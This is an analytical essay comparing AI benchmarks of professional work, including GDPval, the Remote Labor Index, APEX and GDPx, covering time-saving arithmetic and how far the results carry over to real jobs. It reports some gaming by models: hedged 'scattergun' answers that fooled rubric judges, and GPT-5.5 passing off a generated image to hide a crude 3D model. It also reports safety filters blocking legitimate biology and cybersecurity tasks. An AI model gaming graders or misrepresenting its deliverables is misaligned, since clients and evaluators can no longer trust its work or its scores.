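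OpenAI designed GDPval, arranged the grading and sells some of the models it tested. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks as Well* presented the test as an attempt to make the case for AI at work when studies were finding that companies got little from it. A company in this position can influence a trend without falsifying anything, by choosing which older model to start from, how hard to work at getting good results from each model, whether to count ties and when to stop publishing scores.

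Claude's first place in the opening round is good evidence against simple favouritism. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, also accepted the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, although the conference's reviewers would not have repeated the months of grading.

OpenAI shares other AI companies' interest in showing that models are useful and improving quickly, even though GDPval ranked a rival's model first. GPT-4o's score is therefore the weakest evidence for the trend, because a low starting point makes the later rise look larger and OpenAI had less reason to get the best from an old model than a new one. But GPT-4o had the same web search and code tools as the other OpenAI models, and better prompting would have had to more than triple its score to match GPT-5's.

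### What a reader could conclude in September 2025

In September 2025, GDPval gave readers good reason to reject the claim that AI had stopped getting better at professional work. The best models of that year did far better than GPT-4o on well-specified office tasks in 44 occupations. The difference was too large to be explained by chance or a better prompt, and the models could not have been trained on a public copy of the tasks because none existed. The results were also evidence against the suspicion that progress was confined to programming.

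The same reader had no good reason to call GPT-5 a large advance. Its lead over o3 was small and possibly due to chance, so the critics were roughly right about that step. Four models were also too few to show that progress was exponential, or even steady. Mollick's forecast that the next generation would beat the experts was a sensible bet, but extending a straight line through the data would have put the December score still below half.

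GPT-5.2 beat the experts that December. Its score is strong evidence that GPT-5's small gain was a temporary slowdown between larger gains. The evidence is less clean than in the first round, because OpenAI had by then published the tasks, given its models new tools and reported far more ties. Even so, most of the gain remains in the "no ties" scores, and Anthropic's models made a similar advance by the following spring. These results make it very unlikely that progress on this kind of work had stalled in the second half of 2025.

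The scores from March 2026 onwards are much weaker evidence of the pace of progress. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored so close to the likely ceiling that a large improvement and a small one could have produced nearly the same result.

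## What a score implies for time and cost

In its GDPval announcement, OpenAI also estimated that frontier models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". These figures compare an expert's time and pay with the model's running time and the price of using it. OpenAI noted that they leave out human oversight, repeated attempts and the work of fitting a model into a workplace.

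The figures also make GPT-4o, the weakest model, look best. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, it was 327 times faster and 5,172 times cheaper than the experts, while GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. But graders preferred the expert's work to GPT-4o's seven times in eight. Someone who needs the work done cares how long it takes to get an acceptable result, including the time spent checking the model's draft and replacing it if it's bad.

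### One try, then redo the work

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate this from four quantities:

- **H** is the time an expert takes to do the task alone, on average 404 minutes, worth $361 at median wages.
- **R** is the time an expert takes to review the model's work, on average 109 minutes, worth $86.
- **M** is the time the model takes. For GPT-5 this is 404/90, or about 4.5 minutes, at a cost of about 76 cents.
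- **w** is the model's score, which stands for the chance that the expert accepts its draft.

Suppose an expert gives a task to a model, waits for the draft and reviews it. If the draft is good enough, the expert uses it. If not, the expert throws it away and does the whole task. The wait and the review happen every time, but the expert redoes the work only with probability 1 − w. The expected time is therefore

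M + R + (1 − w)H

For GPT-5, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 44 minutes less than the expert would take alone, a speedup of 1.12 times. GPT-4o produces a draft in about 1.2 minutes, but the expert has to redo so many of its drafts that the expected time is 464 minutes, an hour longer than the expert would take alone.

The table gives the results for all four OpenAI models. A figure below 1 means that using the model takes longer or costs more than working without it.

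| | Score (%) | Speed, model alone | Speed, one try | Cost saving, one try | Speed, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 327 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1 | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2 | 161 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0 | 90 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.39 |

Patwardhan and colleagues explain in the revised GDPval paper that they have no time or cost figures for Claude Opus 4.1 because Claude's app didn't show how long the model ran or how much text it processed.

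### The break-even score

A model saves time if M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H, or when w is greater than (M + R)/H. The break-even score is 113.5/404, or 28 per cent, for GPT-5 and about 27 per cent for GPT-4o and o4-mini, which are faster. OpenAI's models therefore passed break-even between GPT-4o, which scored 12.5 per cent, and o4-mini, which scored 29.1. The score needed to save money is lower, at 24 per cent, but GPT-4o is still below it and o4-mini above it.

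This helps explain how people could see models improve and still find them no more useful at work. If a model's score stays below 28 per cent, it can get much better without saving anyone time. Above that, each percentage point saves only about four minutes per task. GPT-5's lead over o3 corresponds to 13 more minutes saved on a task of nearly seven hours, which few users would notice.

The break-even score also depends on task length. At GPT-5's score, and with 109 minutes of review, the model is worth trying only on tasks that take an expert more than 291 minutes. About half the tasks in the gold subset take no longer than that. Short tasks probably take less time to review, though, and models did better on them.

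That last pattern makes the published savings too high, because Patwardhan and colleagues put averages into the formula. If a model succeeds at a one-hour task and fails at a ten-hour task, its average score is 50 per cent and the average task takes 5.5 hours, so the formula gives 2.75 hours of redoing per task. But the expert has to redo the ten-hour task, which averages five hours per task. The published figures don't show how much the savings are overstated.

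### Trying again before giving up

An expert who dislikes the first draft could ask for another. If the expert allows up to n tries before doing the task alone, the expected time is

(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿH

The first part is the time spent on drafts and reviews, and the second is the time spent doing the task by hand after n failures. As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and the total approaches (M + R)/w. For GPT-5 that is 113.5/0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as doing the task by hand. For GPT-4o it is about 882 minutes, more than twice as long as by hand. The break-even score is the same as for one try, so extra tries save more time if the model scores above it and waste more time if the model scores below it.

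This calculation assumes that a second draft is as likely to succeed as the first, even though the model has just failed at the task. If GPT-5 instead always succeeded on 39 per cent of tasks and always failed on the rest, a second try would never help. It would raise the expected time from 360 minutes to 429, which is longer than doing the task without the model.

Real models are somewhere in between. Zeinali and colleagues ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, four times on each of the 220 public tasks and had an AI judge compare the results with experts' work. The first two runs got the same verdict on 77.7 per cent of tasks, counting a tie as a win. GLM 5.2 succeeded about 58 per cent of the time, so two unrelated attempts would have agreed on only about 51 per cent. Four unrelated attempts would have raised the share of tasks with at least one success from about 58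 to 97 per cent. But allowing GLM 5.2 four attempts raised the average value of its successful work by only about a quarter, from $74 to $93 per task.

Patwardhan and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction. An expert who rejects a draft would normally tell the model what was wrong with it, which should improve the next one, and would review later drafts faster. Zeinali and colleagues reran the model without feedback, so they didn't measure how much feedback helps. The figure of 1.39 could therefore be too high or too low, and the one-try figure is a safer guide.

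### Extending the calculation to GPT-5.2

When it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI said the model completed GDPval tasks at more than 11 times the speed of experts and less than 1 per cent of the cost. It didn't publish a new estimate that included review. The calculation below is an extrapolation, not an OpenAI result, and keeps H and R at their earlier values.

If the model is 11 times as fast as an expert, its time, M, is about 37 minutes. With a score of 70.9 per cent, the expected time is 37 + 109 + 0.291 × 404, or about 263 minutes, so the expert finishes 1.5 times as fast as when working alone. The cost falls by a factor of about 1.9.

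| | Model's time (minutes) | Expected time with one try (minutes) | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 464 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 4.5 | 360 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37 | 263 | 1.53 |

GPT-5.2 took about eight times as long as GPT-5 to produce a draft, but it would save the expert far more time. The expected time to complete a task fell by 104 minutes in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and by another 97 minutes in the four months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

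Much of the second gain depends on accepting ties. If the expert accepted only drafts better than their own work would have been, GPT-5.2's score would be 49.8 per cent and the speed-up would fall to 1.16. That standard is too strict for most purposes, but the figure of 1.53 is less certain because the rise in ties from one model to the other is unexplained.

Mollick did a similar calculation in *Management as AI superpower* (One Useful Thing). For a seven-hour task with a 72 per cent chance of success and one hour of review, he estimated an average saving of three hours. The formula would give four hours, so he seems to have allowed about an hour for writing the prompt and waiting. The extrapolation from OpenAI's figures gives a smaller saving of 2.3 hours, mainly because it uses the longer review time.

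### How the assumptions affect the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time, using the one-try formula.

| Assumption | Speed with GPT-5 | Speed with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.12 | 1.53 |
| Writing the request takes 30 minutes | 1.04 | 1.38 |
| Review takes 60 minutes | 1.30 | 1.89 |
| The expert does other work while the model runs | 1.14 | 1.78 |
| The task takes an expert 300 minutes | 1.01 | 1.29 |
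| The task takes an expert 569 minutes | 1.24 | 1.83 |
| Human work also gets 109 minutes of review | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| The expert accepts all usable drafts | 2.2 | not known |

The experts' working times are the least certain input, because the task writers estimated them, whereas OpenAI's software recorded the review times. If the writers overestimated by a third, the true average is about 300 minutes and GPT-5 saves almost no time. The paper's other average for the same tasks, 9.49 hours or 569 minutes, would raise GPT-5's speed-up from 12 to 24 per cent. With either average, using GPT-4o takes longer than working without it.

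Median wages probably understate what such experienced people earn, which makes the dollar savings too low. They have less effect on the relative saving, because higher wages raise the cost of reviewing and redoing the work as well as the cost of doing it by hand. If every wage doubled, GPT-5's cost saving would still be 1.18 times. Zeinali and colleagues found that using mean instead of median wages raised the value of GLM 5.2's successful work by 15 per cent.

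The review time is probably too long for someone who already knows the job, because it includes reading an unfamiliar request and comparing deliverables. An expert who has done this reading would also need less time to redo the task. But the formula doesn't include time for writing the request. GDPval's requests are unusually complete, and an expert who spent more than 44 minutes preparing one would lose all the time GPT-5 saved.

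Treating every losing deliverable as worthless is the largest bias against the models. Other experts judged only about 29 per cent of GPT-5's losing deliverables unfit for use. If an expert accepted everything else, GPT-5 would make the work 2.2 times as fast, although some of the accepted work would be weaker than the expert's own. An expert could also repair a draft instead of starting again. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that GPT-5's speed-up lies between 1.12, if every failed draft must be completely redone, and 3.56, if fixing failed drafts takes no time.

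Even a perfect model could not exceed the upper figure, because the expert still has to review everything. If drafts were instant, the limit would be 404/109, or about 3.7 times. Anyone who checks the work this carefully therefore cannot get the hundredfold speed-up.

Patwardhan and colleagues don't count the time a manager or colleague would often spend checking an expert's work, or the chance that the work is unsatisfactory. Leaving these out also makes the models look worse.

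### The price of missed errors

The formula leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, which makes the models look better than they are. It assumes that the reviewer catches every bad draft. Lijo proposes dividing the saving per task by the number of extra errors per task that get through, which gives the cost per error at which the tool stops being worthwhile.

Trying GPT-5 once saves about $54 per task, but nearly 2 per cent of its deliverables were catastrophic failures. If reviewers missed one in ten of those, about one task in 550 would end in a catastrophic failure. Assuming experts working alone never caused any, the saving would disappear if each failure cost more than about $30,000. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost that much, but a bad itinerary for a hotel guest almost certainly wouldn't.

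Reviewing faster can let more errors through. Lijo tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs written by another model, 30 per cent of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every wrong figure when he told it the true error rate, but when he told it the rate was 3 per cent, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. People may behave differently, but they may also check less if they trust the model more. An expert would need a lot of evidence to stop reviewing safely. For example, to be 95 per cent confident that a model's error rate on one kind of work is below 1 per cent, the expert would have to check about 300 of its drafts and find no errors.

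### Recorded times for experts using AI

Zeinali and colleagues recorded how long experts took to do the GDPval tasks with and without AI, which provides a partial check on these estimates. The times with AI include prompting, waiting, review and correction, though the published results don't give review time separately. When the results are weighted by the size of each sector and occupation, experts using AI took about 23 per cent less time, making them about 1.3 times as fast.

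The experts used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. At Opus 4.7's GDPval score of 80.3 per cent, the formula predicts a speed-up of about 1.8, even if Claude took as long as GPT-5.2 to produce a draft. The comparison is rough because some experts used Sonnet 4.6 and different people did the tasks with and without AI.

The experts may also have used some of the time they saved to improve the work. According to the AI judge, GLM 5.2 matched or beat the work of experts without AI about twice as often as it matched or beat the work of experts with AI. The formula counts only time, so it leaves out any benefit from better work.

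## Tests built on freelance projects and scoring rubrics

The estimates of time saved depend on how often a model's draft is good enough to use, and other tests of professional work produce very different scores from GDPval. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 39 per cent on GDPval, 1.7 per cent on a test made of freelance projects, and 67 per cent on one that marks answers against rubrics. It matters why these scores differ so much, and whether scores on the other tests rose as fast as GDPval's.

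### Freelance work at its real price

OpenAI published SWE-Lancer in February 2025, seven months before GDPval. It consists of freelance programming jobs, and a model that completes one "earns" what the client paid for it. The researchers, including Patwardhan, asked whether a model could earn $1 million this way. Weighting jobs by price sensibly keeps trivial fixes from dominating the score. But SWE-Lancer covers only programming, so it can't show whether models were improving at other work.

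The Remote Labor Index (RLI) extends the idea to many kinds of freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, released it a month after GDPval. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues report in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) that they paid freelancers on Upwork an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Most of the 240 projects in the final set came from Upwork, and 230 are private.

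Each project comes with a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Brand and Burnham describe one of the public projects, which is to use pictures to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it.

Three evaluators compare each AI agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it passes. To pass, it must meet the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would have to accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit for nearly finished work.

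The best agent at launch was Butterfly Effect's Manus, which completed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five, GPT-5 four and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. The results are even worse when weighted by price. GPT-5's four projects had an average price about half that of all the projects, so they made up $1,180 of the $143,991 total, or 0.8 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for GDPval's graders. The higher figure is weak evidence of reliable grading because nearly everything failed, and two evaluators who each rejected 97 per cent of deliverables at random would agree 94 per cent of the time. The researchers also rechecked every deliverable that had passed, which is more reassuring.

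### Why GPT-5 did so much better on GDPval

RLI's projects are bigger than GDPval's tasks. The median RLI project took a freelancer 11.5 hours, compared with 5 hours for GDPval's public tasks, and the average RLI project took 28.9 hours. A bigger project has more parts that can go wrong, and one missing file can be enough for a client to reject it.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers later models, reports that success rates on RLI did not fall as projects got longer. Models still can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which is quick work for a professional, but they can take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

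The kind of work matters much more. GDPval's tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas RLI's mostly call for things like 3D models, floor plans, videos and audio. This is partly because RLI's evaluators had to inspect the results in a web browser, so Mazeika and colleagues left out work such as back-end programming, which doesn't produce anything to look at.

GPT-5 couldn't make videos itself. Brand and Burnham explain that models in its set-up had to use Google's video generator, Veo 3, and lost marks for Veo's mistakes, such as garbled text. Across all the agents in the first round, 46 per cent of deliverables were of poor quality, 36 per cent were incomplete and 18 per cent had corrupt or unusable files. Some had more than one fault. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing,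 image generation, report writing and interactive charts. Models could already match freelancers on some projects that needed only text, code or a single image.

RLI's scoring rule probably doesn't explain why its results differ from GDPval's, because both tests involve comparing two deliverables. GDPval's graders say which of the two is better. RLI's evaluators judge whether a client would accept the work, but they also have the freelancer's version in front of them, and Mazeika and colleagues treat a pass as equivalent to a win or tie against it.

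Grading deliverables only on whether they were usable would have raised GPT-5's score on GDPval, since most of its losing deliverables were still usable. Majority voting doesn't explain the gap either. If three graders each independently accepted 39 per cent of deliverables, a majority would still accept 34 per cent.

RLI's first set-up did hold the agents back. Brand and Burnham report that each project had a one-hour limit and that the agents' computers had little of the relevant software. GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through a command line, but only two when it used a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. After the researchers added software and extended the time limit, Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only nine projects. Most of the gap between GPT-5's two scores therefore probably comes from the work itself.

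### Progress that an absolute score can miss

Under an all-or-nothing rule, an agent gets zero both for an empty folder and for an animation that needs another hour's work. To measure partial success, Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables and judge which was closer to acceptable. They converted these judgments into Elo ratings, with the freelancers' work fixed at 1000.

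Manus had a rating of 509, GPT-5 had 436 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411. All three were far below the freelancers, but the 98-point gap between Manus and Gemini implies that Manus would win about 64 per cent of their head-to-head comparisons. Newer models generally had higher ratings. The automation rates were too low to show this clearly, because the best and worst agents were only four projects apart.

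AI models can improve for a long time while all their work is still unusable. During that time, a relative rating can keep rising while an absolute score stays near zero. A company deciding whether to replace a freelancer needs the absolute score, but the relative rating is better evidence of whether AI has stalled, at least until models complete a fair number of projects.

That began to happen in 2026. The table gives selected results from Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with project counts calculated from the percentages.

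| Model | Automation rate (%) | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.67 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.50 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80 | about 38 |

The last three results, published in July 2026, come from a much better set-up. Each model had up to 24 hours per project and could use more than 30 professional applications and, when needed, a powerful graphics chip. The spending limit rose from $30 to $50 per project, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety didn't report results for an older model in this set-up, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from better tools. But Opus 4.8 had the same tools as Fable 5 and completed only about half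 as many projects.

Fable 5's score has changed slightly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put it at 16.1 per cent. That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6 per cent, well ahead of any other model.

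The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge so that the judge's overall pass rate for four earlier agents matched the human figure of 3.3 per cent. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent, so GPT-5.5's lead over the earlier agents looked about five times as large as it was. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have found the crude model behind it.

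The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. But if a judge scores old models accurately and new ones too high, its scores will exaggerate the pace of progress.

### Mercor's rubrics

Mercor recruits professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers. For its own tests, called APEX (the AI Productivity Index), experts write a rubric for each task and an AI judge decides which criteria a model's work meets. The score is absolute, because the judge doesn't compare the work with a person's.

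The original APEX poses problems from investment banking, consulting, corporate law and primary care medicine, and a model gives a single written answer to each. A model's score is the average share of criteria its answers meet, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit. In *The AI Productivity Index* (2025), Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues expanded the test from 200 cases to 400 and changed the grading, so earlier scores aren't comparable. GPT-5 led the extended version with 67.0 per cent. By late September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 led on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page with 75.6 per cent.

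*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), released in January, is closer to office work. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on each of its 33 simulated projects. Each project contains 166 files on average, including emails, spreadsheets and reports. Each of the 480 tasks requires an agent to find the relevant files and use them, usually to write a short reply. Experts who tried a sample took about 1.4 hours per task.

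These tasks are much shorter than GDPval's, but GPT-5 completed only 18.3 per cent of them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0 per cent. The scores were so low partly because a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have four criteria on average. A model with an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each criterion would have only a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of passing a four-criterion task.

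In practice, models tend to get most of a task right or most of it wrong. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5 per cent of the criteria, from which the formula would predict a pass rate of only 2.4 per cent, but its actual pass rate was 24.0 per cent. The same work still scores higher with partial credit than without it.

The way the experts wrote the tasks also lowered the first scores. They could test a draft on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise it to make it harder. Those three models later scored 18.3, 18.4 and 18.4 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, which the experts had not used to test drafts, beat the more expensive Gemini 3 Pro. This is consistent with the tasks being especially hard for the models used in testing, although Flash also processed about eight times as much text as Pro. If so, later models would improve on the first scores partly because the tasks had not been revised to be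 hard for them.

### How APEX-Agents changed

In July 2026, Mercor discovered that models were raising their scores by hedging. If a criterion required the answer to value a company at $40 million, for example, a model could meet it by listing several possible values, including $40 million, without committing to that figure. Mercor (2026) calls this "scattergunning". Mercor removed some scores from the leaderboard and in September released version 1.1, which no longer rewards noncommittal answers.

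Vidgen and colleagues found that the original AI judge's marks matched human marks on 98.5 per cent of individual criteria. But they tested it on the models available in January 2026. The hedging discovered six months later is another case in which an AI judge was too generous to newer models.

Claude Fable 5.1 was the first leader on version 1.1, with 68.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 75.5 per cent by late September, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* page later listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4. These figures are pass rates rather than partial-credit scores, because Mercor's announcement gives 68.6 per cent as Fable 5.1's pass rate and the leaderboard shows the same number. However, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* says the leaderboard ranks models by the average share of criteria met.

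Even results from the same version may not be comparable. For *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), outside researchers ran APEX-Agents with each model's default reasoning effort and a copy of the test from June. They warn against comparing their scores with the public ones because Mercor used the maximum effort and a newer copy with added sources of financial data. Mercor also warns against comparing scores from different versions of its agent software.

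Vidgen and colleagues also published all 480 tasks with their rubrics and model answers, so developers have had access to an answer key since January. Results on BrowseComp, a public test of web research, suggest that this might matter a lot. GPT-6 Sol scored 89.4 per cent on the original test and 63.2 per cent on Mercor's extended version, which includes new questions. The new questions may be harder, but scores on public tasks can be a poor guide to scores on new ones.

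### Low scores by design

GDPx came out in November 2026 and is owned by SemiAnalysis, which publishes research on chips and AI. In *GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and Patel argue that choosing tasks by share of GDP was a mistake, because AI will earn its first trillion dollars in a few fields where companies can make the best use of it. They chose 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and materials science, and left out government, real estate and insurance. SemiAnalysis developed the test's 206 tasks with 14 specialist companies.

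Claude Opus 5.5 led SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard with 12.0 per cent, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Some models lost points because their safety filters blocked work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and those losses reflect their makers' policies more than the models' abilities.

Kan and colleagues were looking for tasks that the best models could solve less than a fifth of the time, so their results don't show that AI can do only 12 per cent of valuable work. If models had solved half of the tasks, the researchers would presumably have looked for harder ones.

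Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work published a week earlier, also sets a high bar, passing a model only if it meets at least 95 per cent of a task's criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 10.8 per cent, a month after scoring 75.5 on APEX-Agents. In one task, a client asked whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. GPT-6 Astra correctly told her that she would qualify for a tax break on either date, but never mentioned that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. A tax adviser should have warned her, but someone marking only the answer to her question would have found nothing wrong.

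### What people score on the same tasks

A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same tasks. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that Mercor gave simplified versions of its accounting tasks to 12 junior accountants, who scored about 37 per cent on average. GPT-5 scored about 69 per cent on the same tasks, which might have looked mediocre without the comparison. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on all 20 attempts.

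Barton's results are also evidence about progress in 2025, because Mercor ran several generations of models on the same tasks. GPT-4o scored close to zero. OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, scored above the accountants' average, and GPT-5, released that summer, scored well above it. All three models came out before Mercor released its accounting test, so they can't have trained on a public copy of it. The comparison with people covers only four tasks, though, which is too few to measure the size of the improvement from one model to the next.

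### Levels and slopes compared

The next table gives each test's first and latest leading scores.

| Test | Owner | First leader | Latest leader | Changes in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | Same projects, but better tools and more time and money |
| APEX, extended version | Mercor | 67.0% (GPT-5, 2025) | 75.6% (Muse Spark 1.2, September 2026) | None apparent |
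| APEX-Agents | Mercor | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 82.4% (Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026) | New version in September 2026 |
| GDPx | SemiAnalysis | 12.0% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) | Same result | Only one round |

The largest rise, on APEX-Agents, is one of the least reliable because it compares scores from two versions of the test. The table below compares models from the same company on the same version. It uses log-odds because starting scores differ so much between tests.

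| Test | Models | Months | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX, extended version | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 6.1 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| APEX-Agents, original version | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 4 | 4.7 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| APEX-Agents, version 1.1 | Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 2 | 7.7 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Remote Labor Index | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 1.37 | 0.16 |

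The newer model did better in every case, but all these rates are below GDPval's average of 0.26 a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The RLI figure is very uncertain, because GPT-5 had only four successes and GPT-5.5 had the better set-up. GPT-5's true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 4 per cent.

GPT-5.2, which was responsible for GDPval's largest jump, scored 32 points higher than GPT-5 on that test but only 4.7 points higher on APEX-Agents, where Vidgen and colleagues ran both models on the same tasks with the same tools. On APEX-Agents, it nearly doubled GPT-5's score in consulting, from 12.3 to 22.7 per cent, but improved only slightly in law and not at all in investment banking. On RLI, it completed one or two more projects than GPT-5, depending on the effort setting.

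This suggests that part of the December jump was specific to GDPval. On APEX-Agents, most tasks need only a short written answer and both models had the same tools, so better spreadsheets and slides, new tools and extra ties would not have helped GPT-5.2 much.

However, a unit of log-odds can represent different amounts of improvement on different tests. GPT-5.2 attempted each APEX-Agents task eight times. It failed every attempt on 60 per cent of the tasks and passed every attempt on 11 per cent. A slightly better model would gain mainly on the remaining 29 per cent, so its overall score would rise only a little. The same improvement would raise the score much more on a test where the model passed most tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

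Scores on the extended version of APEX are the best evidence for a slowdown. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only six points over GPT-5 in 11 months, even though Mercor ran the newer model at its maximum setting. The top five models are within 2.5 points of one another, and Muse Spark 1.3 scored lower than Muse Spark 1.2. This could be stagnation as Akhtar and colleagues define it, since the scores have bunched together well below 100 per cent.

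The test may be the problem, though. A rubric can include points that a good professional would reasonably leave out, and a model that must answer in a single piece of text can't benefit from getting better at using tools. The leading models improved considerably on APEX-Agents and RLI over the same period, so the limit seems more likely to be in the test than in AI. If experienced professionals also scored about 75 per cent, that would help confirm this.

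These comparisons mostly cover the period after August 2025. For the months before GPT-5, when critics were already saying that AI had stalled, Barton's small accounting study is the only one of these sources that compares successive generations of models on the same tasks. It shows large gains from GPT-4o to o3 and then to GPT-5, broadly in line with GDPval's results.

### Firms that sell expert labour and data

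Most of these tests come from companies that do business with AI developers. Mercor licenses more than 50,000 tasks written by the same network of experts that writes its tests. Scale AI and Surge AI sell training data, and SemiAnalysis developed GDPx with start-ups that build training material for AI agents. Developers can take low scores as a sign that they need more expert data and rising scores as a sign that the data works, so it is hard to say which way these interests would bias a test.

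The commercial link could affect trends more directly. If developers train on tasks that Mercor's experts wrote, their models may learn what those experts look for, and APEX scores would then rise faster than the models' ability to do other work. RLI is partly protected from this because almost all of its projects are private and people judge the results.

Two studies by organisations that don't sell expert labour provide a partial check. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on work that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 per cent on average, counting partial credit. That is much closer to Mercor's scores than to those on GDPx or Surge AI's tax test, which were both designed to be very hard.

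The other study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), examines the pace of progress. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT had experienced workers evaluate how well AI did on over 6,000 tasks, collecting more than 60,000 evaluations. They found that models had improved steadily across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few areas. This is good evidence against the idea that progress was confined to programming. But all the tasks were text-based, so progress may have been less steady on the videos and 3D models that AI struggled with on RLI.

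## How far the results carry over to real jobs

GDPval and the other tests end when the model submits its work. In a job, someone also has to work out what to produce beforehand, then get the result approved and put it to use. A model can therefore produce excellent deliverables without much effect on how much a company gets done.

### The work GDPval excludes

Physical work is the most obvious omission. A nurse's care plan depends on examining the patient, but a test that runs on files has to supply the findings in writing. If a nurse spends a tenth of the day writing such documents, even a perfect model frees at most a tenth of the day.

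GDPval also leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, which experienced people have but have never written down. An account manager may know that one client never reads past the first page, or that the warehouse's stock figures are always a week old. The task writers put the necessary context into the request and its files, so the scores don't measure how a model does when only a colleague knows that context.

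GDPval also leaves out proprietary software, giving the model ordinary spreadsheets and documents, whereas many people work in systems built for their employer. At work, someone has to get the data out of the system and enter the model's results, or the company has to connect the model to it. GDPval excludes tasks that require access to personal data as well. This omission has more to do with whether workers are allowed to use a model than with how well it performs, since a hospital may forbid its staff to send real patient records to an outside company's model.

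GDPval involves no conversation with colleagues or clients. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. A GDPval task would already specify the brief, so a model could write a very good one even if the client ought to settle.

The last omission is revision after feedback, and leaving it out could make the scores too low or too high. A model might fix a losing draft after a comment such as "the totals on page three are wrong." But it might also introduce a new error while correcting the totals, which a test with only one attempt would not detect.

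### Shorter requests and longer tasks

To make the tasks more like ordinary work, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests they gave GPT-5 to 42 per cent of their original length on average. The shorter requests left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, or how to format the result. Professionals graded the results, and GPT-5 did worse than with the full requests. The model had particular trouble working out the missing context.

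Graders judged 89 per cent of the original tasks well specified, but many requests at work are closer to the shortened versions. GPT-5's score on the original tasks therefore probably overstates how well it would do with a two-line email from a manager.

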